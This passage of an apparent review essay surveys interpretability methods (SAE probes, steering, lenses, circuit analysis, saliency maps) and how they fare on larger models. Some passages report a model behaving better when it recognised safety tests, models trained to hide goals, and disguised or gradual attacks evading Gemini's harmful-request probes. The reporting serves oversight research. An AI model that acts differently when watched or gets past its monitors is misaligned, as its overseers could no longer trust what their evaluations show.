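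score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v), with aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v is an ordinary linear probe, and q is a second learned vector that sets each token's weight. Adding this baseline reduced the SAE probes' win rate to 8.7%.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the differences among SAEs of similar age were much larger. More than a year of work on better SAEs had brought no clear improvement on this task. They add that even a perfect list of a model's features might help a probe only slightly, so the results are weaker evidence about how well SAEs explain a model than about how well they work as classifiers.

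### Steering

Steering means altering a model's output by changing its activations as it runs. Wu, Arora and colleagues compared steering methods in *AxBench* (2025), using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answer while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. A language model rated the answer from 0 to 2 on each of these three criteria, and the final score was the harmonic mean of the ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

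Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, with an average score of about 0.9. Adding the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept scored about 0.24, and SAE directions scored about 0.17. The concepts came from descriptions of SAE directions, which should have favoured SAEs, although inaccurate descriptions would have lowered their scores. Linear probes were strong in the detection tests but gave the worst steering directions, scoring about 0.1, perhaps because a probe can pick up information that the model does not use.

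### Reconstruction error and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) draws a wider lesson from these results. The team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between SAEs' reconstruction error and the number of active directions, and had found that "nothing broke" when researchers applied SAEs to frontier models. But perfect reconstruction was unrealistic, and nobody could say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would let an analyst do.

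Average readability scores can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case, an SAE in which a few unreadable directions alone reconstruct the activations, while most directions each respond to one pair of words. The SAEs they trained on Gemma 2 9B IT had about 131,000 directions, and the model's activations have 3,584 numbers. An SAE of this size could copy each activation exactly using 3,584 unreadable directions, and more than 97% of its directions would still be easy to describe. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each direction's score by how often it is active.

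The December article proposes measuring progress on proxy tasks instead. A proxy task gives objective feedback on today's models and stands in for a goal that researchers cannot test directly, such as checking whether a future model is safe. It can be a classification benchmark, but researchers might also train a model to have a hidden goal and ask colleagues who do not know the goal to find it. The article also advises trying the simplest methods first and complicated ones only when those fail.

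Its main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The subtracted direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, so that removing it caused some of the bad behaviour, but Google DeepMind considers this unlikely here.

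According to the same article, SAEs work better as a tool for discovery. Researchers have used them to find that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person or place, and to extract a hidden goal from a model trained to conceal one. One study of classifiers for personal information is also a partial exception to the poor results on classification. SAEs seemed to do better than the alternatives in that study, though not on English-only data.

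### Were the tasks fair to interpretability?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied to the March 2025 results that the probing experiments did not test what people had hoped SAEs would do. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into readable concepts with nothing missing, a probe restricted to a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary one. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help on this task, so the results should lower confidence in interpretability generally more than in SAEs.

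A member of the DeepMind team answered that the change of direction rested on more than this one experiment. Attempts at other tasks had failed, other weaknesses of SAEs had come to light, and the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovery. The team member argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not have been so hard to find uses for them, and that because people want to detect harmful intent, it counts against SAEs that a simpler tool does it better, whatever the reason.

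Marks would rather look for uses where nobody has the data to train a simple tool. Suppose a classifier learns to guess people's professions from their biographies, and gender always goes with profession in its training data. A probe trained on that data cannot separate the two. Marks and colleagues had shown that a person could read the descriptions of the SAE directions behind such a classifier and switch off the ones about gender, which reduced the bias without gender labels.

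Simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task is therefore easier than he had thought and is less confident that the SAE method will work in harder cases, though he still thinks the argument for it is sound. Simple methods have also done well in discovery. When Marks and colleagues asked teams to find a model's hidden goal, SAEs helped, but so did searching the training data by meaning. Google DeepMind doubts that such a search would work as well in practice, because the training data in that exercise contained some obviously suspicious documents. It is still unclear whether SAEs are better than simpler tools for discovery.

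*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Christopher Potts, 2025) defends the field as a whole. Potts answers the objection that neural networks are too complex to understand by arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems built by people, which should make them easier to study than living things. He disputes the claim that interpretability has led to no improvements by citing a 2013 method for visualising image networks, which its developers used to design a better ImageNet classifier, and more recent changes to transformers that came from studying their internal workings. Some of his examples are informal analyses, unlike the methods tested above, so they support studying networks in general more than they support SAEs.

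Potts concedes the sceptics' point on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, interpretability played no part. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on extensive behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

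Others object to measuring progress by proxy tasks. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, interpretability research is judged both on how well it explains a model and on how much it improves some measure of the model's behaviour, and a method can succeed at either one without the other. If only improvement over simple baselines counts, interpretability methods are at a disadvantage because they require the extra work of dealing with a model's internals, and the research that survives will not be the research that explained the most. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, similarly defends the goal of understanding networks fully, and points to progress towards simpler circuits that describe a network's behaviour accurately.

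A proxy task can also stop tracking the goal it stands for. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change of approach but warns that this becomes more likely the more researchers optimise the proxy. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly reasons that it should lie. Such a detector could get a perfect benchmark score and still miss a model that deceives more subtly. Google DeepMind recommends continuing to check the proxy against the goal, and also accepting correct predictions about a model as a proxy task. For instance, if researchers claim that one direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. A correct prediction of this kind is evidence of understanding, which partly answers the complaint about two scoreboards.

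### Do saliency maps help people?

Colin, Fel and colleagues had earlier tested whether saliency maps are useful in practice, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), with 1,150 participants. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes.

Participants first studied example images together with the network's answer and a saliency map. They then looked at new images without maps and guessed what the network would answer. The researchers measured the usefulness of a method as

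U = (accuracy of people who trained with the maps) / (accuracy of people who trained without them)

If people guessed right 60% of the time without maps and 72% with them, U would be 1.2. A value of 1 would mean the maps made no difference. As a null baseline, another group saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of each picture but did not depend on the network, to check whether people did better merely because they had something extra to look at. The six methods tested were gradient maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, and occlusion, which covers parts of a picture and records how the network's score changes.

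The maps were useful in two of three tasks. They helped people notice that a network told huskies from wolves partly by the background, and they helped with a network that classified leaves, a task most people cannot do. None of the methods helped in the third task, where a network sometimes confused similar ImageNet classes.

A likely reason is that a saliency map shows which part of an image the network relies on, but not which features it uses there. If the network relies on snow in the background, the location is enough to reveal the mistake. If it confuses two kinds of fox, the map marks the fox in both cases and doesn't show which detail decided the answer. ImageNet is the largest of the three datasets, but this explanation depends on the kind of cue and would apply equally to a small collection of fox pictures. Common automatic measures of a map's quality also poorly predicted how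 much it helped people.

In a 2021 study, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen asked 320 lay users and 11 experts to decide whether an image classifier's answers were right. On ImageNet photographs, saliency maps were no more effective than a simpler aid, showing people the most similar pictures from the training set. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who saw the maps did worse than the classifier alone.

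### When a model does not explain itself

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with language models, including more recent interpretability methods. The task was again to predict a model's answers from a few examples, but another language model made the predictions instead of a person. The aim was to separate what a tool reveals about a model's internals from what anyone could learn by asking the model.

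They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow hidden rules. Each input described a case through ten fields. In one scenario, the case was a car and the model had to answer whether to buy it. The correct answer depended on a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Some copies also learned to explain their answers correctly, others learned to explain them with a false rule based on unrelated fields, and the rest got no training in explanation.

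GPT-5.1 then received ten of a model's answers, plus one interpretability tool's output for the same ten cases, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. The score was the share of the model's own answers that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. The best possible accuracy with the tool exceeds the best possible accuracy without it by at most

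√(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I measures how much W reveals about Y that D, V and X do not. If I is 0.02, the tool can improve accuracy by at most ten percentage points. If the model's explanation already reveals the rule, I is close to zero and no tool can help much. Evaluations that ignore this may credit a tool with finding something that asking the model directly would also have revealed.

The table shows average accuracy in percent. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way.

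| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation training | Correct explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE directions ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
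| None, with a vote among decision trees instead of language models | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model was the best method when it explained itself correctly. When it did not, only the two gradient-based methods, the plain gradient and RelP, helped. RelP had also made neuron circuits smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. The logit lens, which turns activations at each layer into predictions of the next word, did not reliably help, and neither did SAEs or circuit tracing, which follows influences from one learned feature to another.

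The vote among decision trees, in the last row, is a program with no access to the network's internals. It considers the possible trees that fit the ten examples and takes the majority answer. It did about as well as the plain gradient and came within about three points of RelP. Zhong and colleagues point out that it has an unfair advantage, because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree. But its result also suggests that some of the tools' benefit could come from a better guess about the form of the rule.

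The gradient methods were more clearly useful for finding which fields a rule used. On a measure that combines precision and recall, RelP scored 78.4% for models without explanation training, compared with 61.6% for the ten examples alone. Much of this advantage disappeared in the final accuracy, because predicting new answers also requires knowing the thresholds at which the rule's answer changes.

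To find out why the other tools did not help, Zhong and colleagues used each tool to score every field, then measured what made the scores vary. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP scores, but only 2% in logit lens scores. Which field was being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in logit lens scores. A logit lens score therefore mostly reflected the presence of, say, the colour field, whether or not the model used colour to decide. The scores from SAE directions ranked by gradient had almost no connection to the rule.

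They also gave Claude Code, an AI programming agent, about 25 hours to find a better method. After 78 experiments, it improved on RelP by one to two points, mostly within the margin of error. It tried and discarded more than 45 ideas, including ones based on SAE directions and attention weights.

Zhong and colleagues argue that if the methods struggle in such a simple setting, they are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is reasonable for a method meant to read decisions out of any model. It is less certain for SAEs, because the ones in this test came from Gemma Scope and had not been trained on the altered models, so they may have had no directions for whatever the new rules added to the network. The models were also small, and every hidden rule used fields that the input named explicitly, so the result is little evidence about behaviour that depends on something the model has to infer.

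## Language-model tools retested on other and larger models

The logit lens first became known through results on GPT-2, but it was of little use for recovering hidden rules in Gemma 2 2B. Most tools for looking inside language models were likewise first demonstrated convincingly on one small model. Several groups have since tried these tools on other models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. Many of the results are partial successes, and the failures were often not due to model size.

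### The logit lens

A transformer language model keeps a running activation for each token, and every layer adds something to it:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the activation that enters layer l, and Fₗ is what that layer computes. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = Norm(hₗ + everything that layer l and the later layers add) · W

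In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed skipping the remaining layers:

logit lens scores = Norm(hₗ) · W

The logit lens gives a guess at what the model would predict if it stopped at layer l. On GPT-2, the guesses moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer with each layer.

The logit lens needs no training, so it is easy to try on other models. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported that, on a sample passage, even a modified lens that kept the model's last layer gave no sensible predictions before layer 21 of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

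The lens depends on activations in the middle of the network already having roughly the form that the output matrix takes as input. GPT-2 had this property, and the other models, which come from different developers, lacked it. Size doesn't explain the failures, since OPT 125M is about as large as GPT-2 small, and one of the BLOOM models in the study has 560 million parameters, far fewer than the largest GPT-2.

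Belrose and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. First, later layers may add something that is far from zero on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they always add about 5 to the score of the token "the" and nothing to the score of "cat". If "the" has a score of 1 and "cat" a score of 4 at a middle layer, the lens will rank "cat" first, although the final scores will be about 6 for "the" and 4 for "cat". Second, the same information may take a different form at different layers. In many models, a few of the numbers in the activation also vary far more than the rest, and which ones vary most changes between layers.

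The lens was also biased. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, separately for the lens and the model's final output. The two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

### The tuned lens

Their repair, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

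tuned lens scores = Norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ) · W

The vector bₗ approximates what the later layers add on average, and the matrix Aₗ converts layer l's representation into the form used at the final layer. Training adjusts only Aₗ and bₗ, not the model, to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final predictions.

On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token much better than the logit lens and had far less bias. A lens that Belrose and colleagues trained on LLaMA 13B also worked with almost no loss on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. To check that the lens relied on features the model itself uses, they found the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model. Removing these directions tended to have a large effect on the model's output too.

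Reading predictions from middle layers therefore worked on other models once each had its own lens. But Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that the tuned lens was not better for choosing the layer at which to steer Gemma-2-2B. For each of five kinds of prompt, he picked one answer, such as "November", and took the difference between the average activations of prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. He added this difference to the activations of the other prompts at each of the 26 layers in turn and measured how much more probable the chosen answer became. He then checked whether either lens could find the best layer without this search, by picking the layer where the lens most often gave the right answer. The table shows the steering effect at the layer each lens picked as a share of the effect at the best layer.

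| Kind of prompt | Prompts with the chosen answer | Raw logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74 | 100% | −2% |
| Geography | 56 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Sequences, such as months | 10 | 100% | 47% |
| Word changes, such as opposites | 4 | 99.7% | 88% |
| Analogies | 3 | 100% | 8% |

Billa explains that the model applies its own output matrix to the added direction, without any learned correction. The raw lens measures how well an activation suits that matrix. The tuned lens detects a concept as soon as some translation could reveal it, possibly several layers before the model can turn it into an output. Ordinary probes have this problem to a greater degree. A trained classifier identified the concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

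The comparison is small. Two of the raw lens's four good results used directions derived from only three or four prompts, and Billa warns that fewer than ten may not give a clean direction. The raw lens also selected layer 24 for three of the five kinds of prompt, so always steering at layer 24 would have given the same results on those three.

His broader result is more solid. Across 24 controlled concepts, the raw lens's best accuracy on a concept predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that the lens could not read at all and steering could not move. Without them, the correlation was about 0.5 on the smaller models, such as Gemma-2-2B, and at least 0.84 on Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. Within the Pythia family, the correlation over all concepts rose from 0.42 at 160 million parameters to 0.86 at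 6.9 billion, so the simple lens from GPT-2 became more useful for predicting steering as models grew.

### Finding a circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

A lens shows when a prediction forms, while circuit analysis looks for the parts of the model, and the connections between them, that form it. These parts are usually whole attention heads and MLPs, not the single neurons that Arora and colleagues used in Llama. An attention head moves information between tokens. At the current token it computes a vector called a query, compares it with a vector called a key at each earlier token, and copies a third vector, the value, mostly from the tokens whose keys match best.

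The main test is activation patching. For example, researchers run a model on a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is D and save one attention head's activation. They then run the model on a question whose correct answer is B, replacing that head's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from B towards D, the head carries information about which answer is correct. Researchers can also test a proposed circuit's faithfulness by patching every part of the model outside it, instead of replacing each part's activation with its average.

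Wang and colleagues found the best-known early circuit in GPT-2 small by tracing how the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to study how it picks the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice test. They needed a large model because the version with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 26% of the time, barely above guessing, while the largest did so 68% of the time.

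Chinchilla has 5,200 parts, made up of 64 heads and an MLP in each of its 80 layers. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each part directly raised the score of the correct letter. Just 45 parts, 32 heads and 13 MLPs, supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance on the questions they used. Some of the 32 heads, called "correct letter" heads, look back from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. Other heads, earlier in the model, bring forward the information about which answer is right.

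The techniques had scaled, in the sense that researchers could run them on a model several hundred times the size of GPT-2 small and find a small set of parts that mattered. Explaining what those parts compute was harder. Lieberum and colleagues found that they could compress the queries and keys of the correct-letter heads to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item", and changed the prompts to test this:

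| Change to the prompt | Result with the compressed heads |
|---|---|
| Different separators, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters, such as O, E, B, P, in place of A, B, C, D | Recovered a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 in place of the letters | The full model itself did badly, and the heads seemed not to contribute |

The heads therefore seem to rely partly on a general representation of list position and partly on something specific to the letters A to D. A few lines of pseudocode summarise what the heads do, but variable names such as "item number" are only approximately right.

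This limit on the explanation is weak evidence about the effect of scale. Earlier circuit studies concentrated on which parts matter and how information flows between them, and usually did not use a wider range of prompts to test what that information was. An explanation of a head in GPT-2 small might also have failed if someone had changed the labels. BERT's neurons seemed to have clear meanings until researchers looked at sentences from another source. The study also did not cover how Chinchilla knows the answer, which is presumably the more complicated part.

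### Circuits across training and size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. They used four simple tasks: the John and Mary task, choosing "he" or "she", giving an end year later than the start year, and subject–verb agreement. For each model and task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

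The John and Mary circuit kept the same algorithm across model sizes. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group writes "Mary". Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each model's performance on the task depended on each step. In all the models with 160 million parameters or more, the share was mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

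But the list of heads changed. In the model with 160 million parameters, a head in layer 4 learned to copy the right name after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped doing so after 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance on the task hardly changed. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between model size and circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. The description of the algorithm would therefore be a good starting point for studying another model, but the list of heads would be useless.

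The models also differed in smaller ways. In GPT-2 small, one type of head in the circuit lowered the score of the right name, whereas in Pythia, heads of the same type helped by lowering the score of the wrong one. Tigges and colleagues examined only one family of models, on tasks that small models can already do and larger ones do little better. They consider it quite possible that harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, would show different trends. Answering multiple-choice questions, as Chinchilla does, is such a task, but it cannot be compared across sizes because the smaller versions cannot do it.

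### Models that compensate

Attention heads that take over from one another complicate any method that removes a part of a model and measures the effect. Wang and colleagues had already seen this "backup" behaviour in GPT-2 small, where other heads contributed more when a main one was missing. Lieberum and colleagues suspected something similar in Chinchilla, where some parts with large direct contributions had much less effect when patched. They could not confirm the cause, and suggested that later layers might instead be reducing scores that are too high.

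Suppose an attention head adds 3 to the score of the right answer. When a researcher removes it, a later head that normally contributes nothing adds 2. The score falls by only 1, so the first head looks a third as important as it is. If the later head added the full 3, the first head would look irrelevant. Removing both heads would reveal the first head's true contribution, but a model with 5,120 heads has about 13 million pairs to test, and more than one head may compensate for the loss.

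Tigges and colleagues think the same kind of self-repair may keep performance stable while heads change roles during training, but they did not test this. Self-repair appeared even in GPT-2 small, but it is harder to rule out in larger models because they have more parts that could serve as backups.

### Probes on very long prompts

A probe needs very little computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. The linear probe that Smith and colleagues trained to detect harmful requests was almost perfect, even on out-of-distribution prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that prompt length was a problem.

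The training prompts were short, with attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens. Real users may paste in whole code repositories, so the researchers also tested prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or inside the code. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores:

score = (1/n) · Σⱼ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j, w is the learned direction and n is the number of tokens. It missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones.

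The averaging is enough to cause this. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 500 tokens, 200 of them harmful, the average is 1.4, and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens with the same 200 harmful ones, the average is almost exactly −1, even if the individual token scores are just as accurate.

Several designs address the problem by combining the scores differently. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but a million unimportant tokens with small weights can still outweigh a few important ones. MultiMax keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions. This catches long attacks, but a harmless prompt with a million tokens is more likely to contain one that scores high enough to cause a false positive. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages scores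 within a sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged linear probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 44.78% |
| Sliding-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |
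| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% |

Training on long prompts worked too, but it took 22 times as much computation as training on short ones. The sliding-window probe got most of the benefit from training on short prompts alone. Its overall error was slightly higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Flash only for the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, although the uncertainty in these figures is large. The results informed probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

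The new designs barely reduced the failure in the last column, where a language model had rewritten each attack as part of a story. The selected probe missed over 40% of these attacks, and about a quarter of those that built up gradually over a conversation. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't do much against attackers who adapt. The problem with changes in length had one identifiable cause, whereas an adversary can keep finding new wordings.

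### Carrying a finished tool to another model

When Armstrong and colleagues moved finished tools between models through linear maps, the prompts used to fit each map made a large difference. To measure it, they compared the effect of a carried tool in the second model with that of the second model's own tool:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of own tool − effect of no tool)

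Besides the refusal direction, they moved a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. They tested it on science exam questions (ARC) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine areas | 54% | 16% | 77% |
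| The same questions plus unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool deals with | 102% | 88% | 98% |

A linear map can learn a direction only if its training activations vary along it. If none of the training prompts are harmful, the activations barely vary along the refusal direction, and the map shrinks that direction towards zero. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts restored refusal completely. The ARC result shows that even questions from the same dataset can lack the needed variation. The ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, but without candidate answers, and the correctness direction responds to a question followed by an answer.

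Model size and family made little difference once the map was fitted on suitable prompts. A refusal direction from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters recovered 101% of the effect in one with 70 billion, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%. Agarwal had reported that steering directions transferred poorly below about 1.7 billion parameters, but the two smallest models that Armstrong and colleagues steered recovered 97% and 102%. They think unsuitable prompts also explain earlier reports of maps failing between subject areas. A map they fitted on one area and tested on another usually did worse than predicting the average activation, but a single map fitted on all nine areas worked in all of them.

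The practical benefit of transfer depends on the tool. The same 32 prompts produce an equally good refusal direction in the second model, so transferring the direction saves no work, though it does show that the two models handle refusal in a corresponding way. Transferring the correctness direction was more useful, because the second model's activations did not reliably reveal it without labels. Nobody has yet shown that SAE directions or circuits can be transferred through such maps.

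### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

The method needs the activations of both models. Most people who want to understand a commercial model can see only its output, and have to hope that findings from an open model apply to it. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how well such findings transfer in *Surrogate Fidelity*, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

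Their main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. For each question they calculated the log-odds, log P(yes) − log P(no), which some commercial services reveal. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed. A large change means the answer depends on that sentence. For each pair of models, they calculated how much of the variation in one model's changes could be predicted from the other's (r², where 1 means perfect prediction).

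The median r² between pairs of models was 0.718 for their predictions and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. Every pair agreed less on the effects of deletion than on the predictions. An auditor who chose an open model because it gave the same answers as a closed one could easily be wrong about which parts of a passage the closed model relied on.

The gap is partly an artefact of the measure. Models that are usually right will agree on predictions because the right answers are the same, and this made the models look more alike than they were. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² was 0.66 over all questions, but Chlenski and colleagues found that it was 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was no. When both models answered correctly, agreement on sentences could exceed agreement on confidence. It is fairer to conclude that agreement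 was moderate on both counts.

Attention patterns give an even more misleading impression of how similar models are. The amount of attention on each sentence agreed closely across open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but it predicted almost nothing about which sentences changed the answer (0.005). The test could not include the Claude and GPT-5 models because their services do not reveal probabilities, so it leaves out some of the models for which people most need a stand-in.

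### Building the explanation in

Another response is to build explanations into a model during training instead of adapting tools to finished models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at Guide Labs did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts and inserted a module just before the model's output matrix. The module expresses the activation as a sum of concept directions plus a remainder for whatever the concepts miss. The score of each possible next token is then exactly the sum of one contribution per concept and one from the remainder, and a user can turn a concept up or down directly.

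Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across a thousandfold range of compute. They report that the module caused a small performance penalty that stayed constant, although people have long assumed that the penalty from such constraints grows with model size. Their measures of interpretability improved with scale, including the accuracy of the model's concept predictions and the share of its output that passes through concepts instead of the remainder. Their largest model, Steerling-8B, scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

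These are the developers' own measures of their model, and some could improve for reasons unrelated to understanding. Larger models tend to be better at tasks in general, including predicting concept labels. A concept with an accurate label may also work differently inside the model from what its name suggests, as the descriptions of SAE directions sometimes did. The model is also far smaller than the most capable ones, so the claim that the module would take up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters is an extrapolation. Still, the work is one of the few attempts to measure how interpretability changes over a wide range of model sizes while holding the recipe fixed.

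### The missing denominator

A list of failures alone isn't enough to work out how often methods fail, because twenty methods that broke on larger models could be out of 25 that researchers tried or out of 2,500. A method that works as expected in a larger setting is also less likely to be the subject of a paper and more likely to become a routine tool that nobody thinks to list. Such a list would leave out adversarial training on ImageNet and SAEs on GPT-4, or include them only for their shortcomings.

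Whether a method counts as a failure also depends on how much of the research one considers. In 2021, the logit lens had failed on GPT-Neo. Two years later it had a working successor, and by 2026 the original was the better choice for one particular job. The averaged probe for Gemini missed 99% of long attacks, but the same paper includes a fix. The Chinchilla result could count as a success or a failure, because researchers found the relevant heads but only partly explained what they compute.

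Reports of success are biased in the opposite direction. Belrose and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues, and Madsen and colleagues all evaluated tools they had built, and developers have more reason to keep adjusting a method that performs poorly than one that performs well. Including their results alongside the failures gives a more complete picture but not a reliable failure rate.

Estimating how often methods fail in larger settings requires choosing the methods before anyone knows the results and testing them all in the same way. The benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built to compare IRM and its rivals with ordinary training came close to this, but it covers one kind of problem, and its methods had already been selected for publication. Nobody seems to have done the same for interpretability tools by taking a fixed list of methods that worked on GPT-2 small and running the same tests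 on a series of larger models.
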